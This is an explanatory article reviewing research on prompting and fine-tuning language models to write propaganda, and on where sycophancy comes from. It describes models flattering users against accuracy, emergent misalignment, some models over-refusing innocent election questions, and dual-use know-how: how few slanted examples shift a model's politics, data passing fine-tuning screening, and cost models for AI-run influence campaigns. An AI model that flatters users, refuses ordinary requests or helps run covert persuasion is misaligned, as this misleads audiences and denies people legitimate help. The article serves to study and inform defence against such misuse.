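# Fine-tuning and prompting language models to write propaganda, and whether agreeable models are easier to misuse

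## What does it mean to turn a language model into a propaganda tool?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, to draft letters, summarise documents and answer questions. The same ability is useful to anyone who wants to produce political persuasion in quantity, whether a ministry, a party, a marketing firm for hire or a lone enthusiast. The operator, meaning the person or group using the model for this purpose, can either prompt it or fine-tune it. Prompting means steering the model with written instructions, without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, until the desired leaning or style becomes part of the model.

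Propaganda is content made to shape an audience's views in its producer's interest. An influence operation is an organised effort, usually covert, to change what a target audience believes or does. Both definitions stay close to those in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed study from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Propaganda and influence operations overlap, but propaganda can be open about its source. For example, the Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, notes that a government's speeches and press releases can count as propaganda.

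Neither definition requires propaganda to be false. The Congressional Research Service notes that propaganda can be misleading but true, and the Social Science Research Council's definition, quoted by the aid alliance InterAction, includes true information in a manipulative frame. For example, a website could accurately report every burglary by a recent immigrant and no burglary by anyone else. Each article would pass a fact-check, but a regular reader would get a false picture of who commits burglaries. Hiding the origins of true information can also mislead people, and the Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* treats an operation that does this as unacceptable in a democracy. A filter that looks only for false claims will therefore miss a good deal of propaganda.

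Goldstein and colleagues list two aims an operation can have besides changing people's minds: rousing people who already agree and distracting people from an unwelcome story. The quality of each message matters much less for distraction, so a mediocre model may be good enough.

### How a model is made, and where an operator can step in

The first stage is pretraining. A developer trains a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, on an immense amount of text, adjusting the weights so that the network predicts the next word better. This stage is expensive. Goldstein and colleagues put the cost of a leading model in 2022 at tens of millions of dollars or more, although one company, MosaicML, had by then matched the quality of OpenAI's GPT-3 for under $500,000. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow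 instructions. Given the question "What is 15 times 37?", a base model may well continue with a second arithmetic question, as if it were writing an exam paper.

In instruction training, or supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on pairs of requests and good responses until it answers requests instead of continuing their text.

The developer then trains the model on human approval, a step researchers call preference training. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Commercial developers also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed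 with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities the company tries to reward. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training and the filters around the finished product make up a model's guardrails.

An operator usually starts with a model that has already been trained. Prompting it needs no technical skill, and the operator can change the message within the hour as the news changes, but the instructions work only while they are in the model's context. Fine-tuning takes examples, computing power and some expertise, but the slant or voice then persists without repeated instructions.

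The choice of where to run the model matters at least as much. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers use it without holding the weights. The operator gets a strong model and needs no hardware, but the developer can monitor what the operator does with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operatives had also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and these shed light on campaigns that nobody had yet attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but only on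 the developers' own machines, where they can inspect and restrict the fine-tuning.

An operator who uses an open-weight model downloads the weights and runs them privately, so the developer can't see how the model is used and has no account to close. The operator can fine-tune the model without restriction and weaken its guardrails. An open-weight model altered to rarely refuse requests is called an "uncensored" model. However, the operator has to supply the hardware and expertise, and may have to accept a weaker model. In 2022, the largest freely downloadable model was two to three times smaller than the largest private ones. Goldstein and colleagues judged at the time that fine-tuning such a model was beyond most individuals but feasible for any state and many firms.

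The two routes differ less than they seem to. A developer will probably give marketing firms access to a hosted model because they have many legitimate uses for it, but some of those firms also sell covert political campaigns. Running a model at home hides the operator from the developer, but the operator still has to get the text to an audience, usually through social media accounts that the platforms can examine. Planting propaganda on the web for models to learn from during pretraining is different because it affects models that other people run. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes evidence that state media already influence some models' answers this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

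### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that models are trained to win human approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found the behaviour in five AI assistants and examined the human choices used in such training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

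Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias of this kind can grow. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model might either go along with it or correct it. The reward model learns its scores from the raters' choices, typically by assuming that

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If raters lean towards agreement, agreeing answers tend to end up with higher scores. Training then reweights everything the model might say:

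new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Say the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, agreeing answers score one point above corrections, and β is 1. Agreement rises to about 40%. Had the model agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, the same training would lift it to less than 3%. A model that already gives the right answer nearly every time has little room to drift.

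In this account, sycophancy is a bias towards the user's view, whichever side that is. Raters can reward agreement with users who favour a policy and with users who oppose it, and the model learns to please both. Sycophancy therefore differs from slant, which is a political leaning that stays the same whoever is asking.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's wrong answer. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they then had the model produce several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

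A similar problem occurred in a live product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

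More recent work suggests that preference training contributes to sycophancy but is not its only source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after every stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After instruction training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by about four percentage points on average. However, the models were small, and larger models had written much of their instruction data. Those larger models had been through preference training, so the data may have reflected raters' tastes.

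Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with separate origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. The first behaviour is shifting towards an answer that the prompt endorses. Every base model already did this, and shifted further when the endorsement came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. The second is giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The base models they could test mostly kept their answers when the user merely expressed doubt, while every version with later training gave way more often than its base. This behaviour was present after instruction training, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another.

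Human raters also favour agreeable answers less consistently than is often assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences between pairs of answers. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, which drew on raters from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. Often the user was right, so agreeing was the proper response. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in one collection favoured the more validating answer by 23 points, while raters in another slightly disfavoured it. The preferences a developer collects therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and how they are asked. The paper also found that placing a description of the user directly before the question, with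 no additional training, raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

Shapira and colleagues' theory is consistent with most of this. It predicts that sycophancy will rise where raters favour agreement and fall where they do not, so one would expect roughly the mixed record found over nine comparisons. The newer studies undermine the idea that a model without approval training would be free of sycophancy. An operator who starts from an ordinary instruction-trained model should expect some sycophancy from the outset.

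### Two senses of "agreeable"

People who worry that agreeable models are easy to misuse may have either of two things in mind.

Compliance means that a model does what its operator asks. For example, if a mining company's publicist asks for a letter to the local newspaper, written in the voice of a retired teacher, that praises the new pit and leaves out the polluted stream, a compliant model writes it.

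Flattery of the audience is sycophancy towards the people the propaganda is meant to influence. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that everyone who objects to the pit is a paid agitator. The chatbot congratulates the resident on seeing through them, though it has no evidence that anyone was paid.

Technical writing tends to blur the difference because it calls whoever is typing the "user". In the first case the user is the publicist, and the newspaper's readers never touch the model. In the second the user is the audience, and there may be no operator. The word "compliance" can also mislead, since Yao and colleagues use it for a model giving in to a user's objection, which is sycophancy in the sense above.

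Compliance and flattery can also conflict. If a chatbot for residents is given the publicist's instructions and a resident complains about the stream, compliance means defending the pit, while flattery means giving in to the resident. If the resident already likes the pit, the same reply is both compliant and flattering, and the chatbot becomes a small echo chamber, a setting in which people mostly meet views that match and reinforce their own. A model could in principle refuse every request for propaganda and still flatter its users, or write whatever an operator wants and still correct the readers who talk to it. Developers want models to be largely compliant, since instruction training is meant to make them follow instructions, but few developers set out to make models flatter users.

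### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and colleagues published their forecast in January 2023, drawing on an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. It reflects the language models of that time, which could write about 1,500 words at once but lost coherence over long passages. A free, easy-to-use tool for producing state-of-the-art text was still only a possibility. They described their scenarios as possibilities, not inevitabilities, though they were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists in some form.

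They sorted the expected changes into actors, behaviour and content. On actors, they expected cheaper writing to attract more propagandists, of more varied kinds, and to favour firms that sell influence campaigns. Small precedents already existed. One researcher had fine-tuned a downloadable model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts there. A medical student had submitted machine-written comments to a public consultation on healthcare in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people.

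On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. Part of the reasoning was simple arithmetic. If generating text costs next to nothing, the remaining expense is the person who checks it, and a model saves money whenever

posts a person can review in an hour ÷ posts a person can write in an hour > 1 ÷ share of the model's posts that are usable.

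If only one post in five is usable, the model still saves time as long as a person can read five posts in less time than it takes to write one. Even models from 2022 could plausibly save time this way in crude campaigns. This comparison leaves out the cost of building accounts and finding an audience.

On content, the researchers expected language models to improve the writing of propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. They also expected campaigns to become harder to detect, because investigators often catch campaigns by spotting the same text on many accounts. OpenAI's summary of the study added that if developers kept the best models behind monitored services, propagandists would probably turn to open-source ones, and states might invest in the technology themselves.

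Goldstein and colleagues were less sure how much operators would gain from a more capable model. If most campaigns depend on posting many short messages, there may be little reason to pay for one. They also did not settle whether a model specialised for influence would work better than a generic one. They thought fine-tuning a smaller model would likely be cheaper than building a large one, but could not say by how much.

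## How much training does it take to give a model a political slant?

A few hundred written examples are enough to give a model a political slant, and in some experiments 50 or 60 were enough. The 2023 forecast left open how much fine-tuning would cost. That cost includes hardware, developers' fees and the slanted text itself, and researchers have since measured how much of that text a model needs.

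Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5, a hosted model from OpenAI. Both models are long out of date and the exact figures are now only of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the data and much of the method.

### A thousand answers on one topic

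Chen and colleagues started with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They had GPT-4 write similar questions until there were about 1,000 on each of six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question, each under 100 words and without naming a political side. On whether buying a gun should require a licence, for example, the left-leaning answer compares gun licences to driving licences, while the right-leaning answer appeals to the Second Amendment and calls for better enforcement of existing laws.

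The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each topic and leaning. Before training, they removed any question that touched on one of the other five topics, so that a copy trained on guns would see nothing about, say, race. Each copy then answered questions on all six topics, and GPT-4 labelled every answer left, right or neutral. The bias score sums up the labels:

bias score = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

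The score runs from −1, when every answer leans left, to +1, when every answer leans right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about taxation, and 60 answers lean left, 25 are neutral and 15 lean right. Its score is 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45. After fine-tuning, 20 answers lean left, 25 are neutral and 55 lean right, so its score is 0.55 − 0.20 = +0.35. The shift is the difference between the two scores, here +0.80, and the largest possible shift is 2.

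A model can score zero by giving only neutral answers or by giving equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning ones. Before any tuning, Llama-2-7B scored almost exactly zero on immigration, but only 2% of its answers were neutral. The rest split nearly evenly between left and right.

The table shows the scores after training on right-leaning answers about crime and guns. The scores are calculated from the label shares that Chen and colleagues published.

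| Topic tested | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | +0.27 | −0.78 | +0.80 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.35 | −0.85 | +0.34 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.29 | +0.71 |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.63 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.52 | +0.50 |

After right-leaning training, GPT-3.5 ended up right of centre on all five topics it had not trained on. The effect on Llama-2-7B was less consistent. It lost most of its left lean on race without acquiring a right lean, and its scores on immigration and science did not change. Training the same model on right-leaning answers about immigration even moved its gun score slightly to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25. Left-leaning training moved both models to the left on every topic.

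To find out how few examples would be enough, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on smaller sets of answers about gender and sexuality, then scored it on the economy, race and immigration. With 100 left-leaning examples, the scores on the economy and race came close to −1, and the immigration score fell from about zero to about −0.7. With 100 right-leaning examples, the economy and race scores moved well to the right, and larger sets added less and less. But the immigration score barely moved with 100 right-leaning examples, and reached only +0.22 with the full set of about 1,000.

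In another test, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted examples into a public collection of 52,000 general instructions and answers. Only about 2% of the training set was slanted, but Llama-2-7B still shifted substantially. This suggests that ordinary material does not cancel the effect of 1,000 slanted examples, ten times as many as in the smallest test. The experiment did not test whether 2% would be enough in a smaller set, such as 20 slanted examples out of 1,000.

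### Does the score measure a slant?

Since GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the results, the tuned models may have learned only GPT-4's idea of how a partisan writes, which GPT-4 would then recognise. Chen and colleagues anticipated this problem and had three people label a sample of 180 answers. Their labels agreed fairly well with GPT-4's, although the answers were written by GPT-4 rather than the tuned models. The researchers also gave the tuned models the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements written by people, which scores respondents on an economic and a social scale. Under the test's own scoring, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whatever the training topic.

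A changed score on the compass test is poor evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of its training data. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. Scores changed significantly in 24 of 32 comparisons after training on political text, and in 26 of 32 after training on neutral text. The check by Chen and colleagues is more reliable because left-leaning and right-leaning training moved the models in opposite directions, which a general disturbance from fine-tuning would not do, though it is less certain how far the models moved.

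In my reading of the evidence, the wording of the test questions matters more, because the instructions told the models to take a distinct political position.

The bias score therefore measures which side a model takes when told to take one. Someone who asks the same model about border policy without telling it to take a side might get a neutral answer.

The two sets of training answers also differed in how clearly they leaned. When GPT-4 graded the answers it had written, it labelled more than 97% of the left-leaning ones as left on five of the six topics. It labelled only 43% of the right-leaning answers on gender and 35% of those on science as right, and most of the others as neutral. A set of 100 right-leaning examples on gender therefore held perhaps 43 clear ones. This may partly explain why such a set had so little effect on the model's answers about immigration, though it did shift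 them on race and the economy.

Measuring a model's slant, however accurately, does not measure how well it writes propaganda. The models wrote short opinions on American survey questions, and those opinions did not have to convince anyone. An operator usually wants to argue for something more specific, such as a port authority renewing its contract with a particular shipping company. A model that leans right on guns and taxes is no better prepared to make that argument. Researchers who tune models for persuasiveness directly test whether readers change their minds.

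### Do more capable models shift more?

Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are more vulnerable to this kind of training. GPT-3.5 did shift more than Llama-2-7B in the main experiment. When the researchers added two more models, the final scores lined up with model size, but the amount each model shifted did not. The cleanest comparison of size is between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which share their training data, and there the larger model shifted less. The researchers attributed this to its stronger left lean at the start.

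The result also depends on whether the training leans left or right. When Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from another company, graded the compass answers, right-leaning training shifted GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 and Llama-2-7B by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-leaning training shifted Llama-2-7B more than GPT-3.5 on four of the six training topics.

Better models plausibly pick up a political slant from fewer examples, as they do with other patterns, but the evidence so far is thin. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support. Seven open-weight models answered the political compass test while playing invented characters, and the larger models' answers moved over a wider range. But the study used prompting, not fine-tuning, and a model that plays an assigned character more fully is more compliant but not necessarily easier to retrain.

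### Neighbouring positions are harder to separate

A campaign aimed at one wing of a party would need finer categories than left and right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to train models to express five American political positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected public statements by 447 politicians, sorted the politicians by the bills they had co-sponsored, and used GPT-4o to turn the statements into questions and first-person answers. They added exercises such as ranking statements and completing sentences from party manifestos, then trained three small open models, Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3.

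Fine-tuning clearly separated models with distant political positions. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left and centre models were 7.4 points apart after fine-tuning, compared with 2.4 points when the researchers only told untuned models which position to take. Models with neighbouring positions stayed close. The progressive-left and left-wing models were about one point apart and the right-wing and conservative-right models about two, and neither gap was statistically significant. In a simulation of co-sponsoring bills in Congress, scored from 0 for the far left to 1 for the far right, the two left-leaning versions of Llama-3 scored 0.26 and 0.28.

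After a model had been through the training, also naming the position in the prompt added little. Paschalides and colleagues used thousands of examples for each position, so their work offers little evidence about the minimum needed. It does suggest that extra data improves precision less than one might expect, at least in models of this size.

### Newer models and milder text

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and repeated the main tests on Gemma-3, an open-weight model from Google. Their training text was much milder than GPT-4's partisan opinions: 200 technical questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that emphasised either market failures or government failures. The answers mentioned no parties,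 politicians or culture-war topics, and they passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

GPT-4.1 still shifted on all ten subjects it hadn't been trained on in the main test, including criminal justice, medicine and the environment. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), it moved an average of about 0.2 in the direction of its training. A smaller set of 62 answers to practical business questions produced about three quarters of the effect, and a set of about 50 answers on workplace policy produced about 90% of the leftward effect.

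This experiment avoids the main weakness of the 2024 one. Claude models wrote the answers, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on them, and judges from three companies agreed closely on the results. In another test, which used no judge, the model had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Untuned GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time. This rose to 86% after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics and fell to 42% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics. Human-written text from the websites of American think tanks also shifted the model, but by less.

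In the most important control, training GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the same economics questions also moved it to the right, by about 0.05 on the main scale. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, the model went from −8.4 to −4.0 after right-leaning training and to −3.5 after balanced training. GPT-4.1 starts so far to the left on these tests that even balanced text can move it to the right, so some of its apparent right-wing slant after training may be a weakening of its original left-wing slant. Chen and colleagues had no such control, and their models also started on the left, so their rightward shifts probably include some of this effect.

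Diluting the slanted answers with general text worked better in this experiment than in the 2024 one. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of general ones, the rightward shift nearly vanished, while about half of the leftward shift remained. Chen and colleagues had found a substantial shift even with 50 times as much general text. The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but one likely reason is that Chen's 1,000 openly partisan answers are a much stronger signal than Graham's 200 academic ones. If so, the amount of slanted text and how openly it takes sides matter more than its share of the training set.

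Gemma-3 shifted in the same directions but by less, about 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Balanced answers moved it further right than right-leaning answers did. Neither model is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem in writing before answering, so we don't yet know whether reasoning models are as easy to slant.

### Why a slant spreads to other topics

Researchers have studied this kind of spread mostly as "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming. Other teams got similar results with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

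A common explanation is that a model learns during pretraining which opinions and habits tend to go together, because this helps it predict text by millions of different writers. Someone who writes that high taxes discourage work, for example, is more likely than average to favour long prison sentences. Fine-tuning then changes the weights to make the training answers more probable. If those answers are all about economics, the model could learn a narrow rule about economics, or it could shift towards writing like the sort of person who gives such answers. Both changes fit the examples, and nothing in them discourages the broader one. According to the research that Graham and colleagues review, the broader change is also easier for a model to learn, and some teams have found internal features, resembling a persona, that drive emergent misalignment. Graham and colleagues suspect that something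 similar spreads a political slant from topic to topic, but they have not tested it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from inside the models. The researchers trained four open models on the answers from the 2024 experiment, then compared the neurons, or individual units of the network, in the left-leaning and right-leaning versions. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly whatever the training topic. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved to the right on all topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

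They also froze the general neurons during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, this reduced their measure of unwanted shift on other topics from 0.63 to 0.42 on average, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. The general neurons therefore account for part of the spread, but about two-thirds of it remained. In a version of the same model, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a single direction in the internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic congressional text. Pushing the activity along that direction changed what the model wrote. If many topics share one such direction, training on any of them could move the others.

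Fine-tuning on a non-political topic can shift a model's political answers in unexpected directions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to name favourite sports teams from coastal states and another to name teams from the South. Each copy was trained on about 100 examples. Terry predicted that the coastal copy would become more liberal and the southern copy more conservative. Instead, both copies' political answers changed in much the same way, showing more support for both gun rights and abortion. Some of their explanations were incoherent, so the training may simply have damaged the models.

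Musical taste, by contrast, had a large political effect. After training on 100 conversational answers that favoured country music over hip-hop and pop, GPT-4.1 scored in the right-authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, it agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag. The effect may have been larger because these answers included reasons and attitudes, such as a complaint about filthy lyrics, while Terry's were only team names.

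Narrow training can also make a model more sycophantic. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, then gave it messages from users with dangerous delusions, such as plans to stop taking essential medicine. Its score for pushing back, where 1 is full resistance, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on the academic economics answers raised the score to 0.82, whichever way they leaned. A model can thus acquire a political slant without becoming more sycophantic, although training on right-leaning business advice lowered the score to 0.51.

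## Is fine-tuning needed, and what does it save?

An operator can usually get a model to argue a political position in a consistent voice by prompting alone. Fine-tuning costs money up front, which the operator recovers only if it noticeably reduces the number of unusable drafts or avoids some other expense, such as repeated bans from a hosted model. Whether it saves money overall depends on how well the prompted model already writes, how many posts the campaign needs and what people would charge to write them.

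### What prompting alone achieves

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, prompted four small models to write as eight invented people, without changing the models' weights. Each persona's description set a political position, a style, a tone and an attitude, such as sceptical or inclined to agree. The models wrote replies to 180 discussion threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In every thread, each model wrote two replies as each persona, one to the original post and one to the comment that the poster had credited with changing their view, for a total of 11,520 replies. The tests ran on a powerful laptop, according to *AI Propaganda Factories*, Olejnik's (2025) summary for King's College London.

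Another model gave each reply three grades from 1 to 5, for how well its style, tone and political stance fitted the description. The fidelity score is the average of the three grades, and typical scores were between 4.1 and 4.3. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

The choice of model made little difference, accounting for at most about 5% of the variation in fidelity and in a separate score for sticking to the assigned ideology. The persona mattered more. When the judge could see the thread as well as the reply, a warm, motivational moderate gained up to 0.47 points, while a right-winger described as both empathetic and sarcastic lost up to 0.59. That drop is not surprising, since the description nearly contradicts itself. However, all four models were small and of the same generation, so the experiment does not rule out that a much stronger model would do better. Each statistical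 comparison also used only 32 averages, too few to detect modest differences.

Replies became more extreme when the model was countering an argument. For the far-left and far-right personas, the judge flagged 42–64% of direct replies and 69–85% of rebuttals as forceful and openly ideological, depending on the model. Olejnik did not calculate this figure for the milder personas, so the result doesn't show that arguing makes a moderate persona extreme. Perhaps an opposing argument gives the model something definite to attack. Tone still made a large difference. An aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona produced such content in 94–97% of its rebuttals, compared with 37–67% for a calm, analytical one.

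No human graded the text. The judge was Qwen3, one of the four models that wrote it, and a model may favour its own work. Qwen3 gave its own replies the lowest fidelity scores of the four, so favouritism is probably not the main problem. The larger uncertainty is what a score of 4 would mean to a human reader. Olejnik repeated the grading with the randomness turned off and got almost the same scores, but that doesn't show the scores are right. The experiment also did not measure persuasion. The models often missed the requested length of 300 characters. Only 3–25% of direct replies and 20–59% of rebuttals came within a fifth of it. An operator with exact requirements would have to discard or trim much of the output.

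*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) used human readers and tested 13 models, released between 2019 and 2024, on material about British elections. Its 2,200 requests covered four kinds of text: the opening of a news article, the profile of a fake account, a post reacting to the news and a reply agreeing with the post. Half the requests concerned voting, such as a false change of polling date in a named town, and the rest concerned claims about real members of Parliament. Only three models refused more than 10% of the requests on either subject. All three refused more often when asked to write in a right-wing voice, and two of them, Llama 2 and Gemma, also refused some innocent questions about elections.

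The researchers then showed 2,340 people a mixture of texts, half from one of the models and half from human writers, and asked them to say which was which. For nine of the 13 models, people judged the model's texts to be human-written more than half the time. The rates were highest for Llama 3 (62%) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%), whose texts were, on average, judged human more often than the human-written ones. The human writers were researchers, though, and a professional propagandist might have set a higher standard. The participants were also looking for machine-written text, unlike most people scrolling through a feed.

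Small open-weight models did about as well in this test as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models were least convincing when they wrote about a false date for local elections in London. Readers took those texts for human 44% of the time on average, compared with 48% and 53% in the two experiments about a member of Parliament. Fine-tuning on local writing might help with local detail, but Williams and colleagues did not try it.

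Recent models refuse much more often when the user openly asks for a falsehood. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for false news articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance. When the researchers simply asked, the models refused 68% of the requests to invent an article and 85% of the requests to turn a true article into a misleading one.

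The difference from Olejnik's result of zero refusals probably reflects the task more than the models. Olejnik asked for opinions, and developers generally want a model to be able to argue a political position in a chosen tone. Williams and colleagues don't think models should necessarily refuse all of their requests either, since many of the texts are harmless when read one at a time. Guardrails therefore hinder an operator who wants invented news far more than one who wants a thousand partisan comments.

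### When a model is cheaper than a writer

Micah Musser, one of the co-authors of the 2023 forecast, later put prices on its comparison between reviewing posts and writing them. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, considers an operation in which a model drafts short social media posts and a worker approves, lightly edits or discards each one. A simplified version needs four quantities:

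- c, the cost of generating one draft
- r, the cost of having a person review it
- p, the share of drafts that are usable
- h, the cost of having a person write a post from scratch

If one draft in four is usable, the operator needs four drafts on average to get one post, and in general 1/p drafts. The operator pays c + r for every draft, including those that end up in the bin. The model therefore saves money when

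(c + r) ÷ p < h.

Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so h is 40 cents. The same worker can review 75 drafts an hour, so r is 8 cents. If generating a draft costs 1 cent, each draft costs 9 cents to generate and review. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, a finished post costs 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 cents, slightly less than a human-written one. If only a fifth are usable, it costs 45 cents, and the operator would do better to hire writers. The operator breaks even when 9 ÷ 40, or 22.5%, of the drafts are usable. If three-quarters are usable, a post costs 12 cents, a saving of 70%.

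Musser used wide ranges because few influence operations disclose their finances. Journalists' reports on Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Based on studies of programmers who use AI to complete their code, Musser assumed that reviewing a post is two to ten times as fast as writing one. Across 10,000 random combinations drawn from these ranges, the break-even share of usable drafts averaged 25%, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million on average, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

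Nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even share comes from the speed of reviewing. The same low-paid worker does the writing or the reviewing, so r is simply h divided by the speed-up. Dividing the whole condition by h gives

p > 1 ÷ speed-up + c ÷ h.

The wage drops out of the first term, and the second is small. If reviewing is twice as fast as writing, more than half the drafts have to be usable, and if it is ten times as fast, little more than a tenth do. The speed-up depends on what the reviewer has to check. A worker can approve an insult in seconds, but checking a post about a disputed local planning decision may take nearly as long as writing it. The 25% figure is therefore more believable for short, crude posts than for careful ones.

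### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Suppose fine-tuning costs F and raises the usable share from p₀ to p₁. Each usable post now costs (c + r)/p₁ instead of (c + r)/p₀, so the operator recovers the money after

F ÷ [(c + r) × (1/p₀ − 1/p₁)] usable posts.

Musser used $600 for F, roughly what a Stanford team spent in 2023 to bring a small open model to about the level of GPT-3.5. The figure is old and the true cost varies with the job, but the volume is proportional to F, so at $60 every number in the last column below would be a tenth as large. The table keeps the 9 cents per draft from the earlier example.

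| Usable share with prompting | Usable share after fine-tuning | Posts needed to recover $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | about 2,400 |
| 70% | 85% | about 26,000 |
| 90% | 95% | about 114,000 |
| 95% | 97% | about 307,000 |

Fine-tuning takes longer to pay for itself as prompted models improve, because they produce fewer bad drafts for it to eliminate. The slanted training examples need not cost much, since a few hundred can shift a model's politics. Olejnik's results suggest that the usable share is already high for short, opinionated replies, but they aren't conclusive because no experienced editor judged which replies were fit to post.

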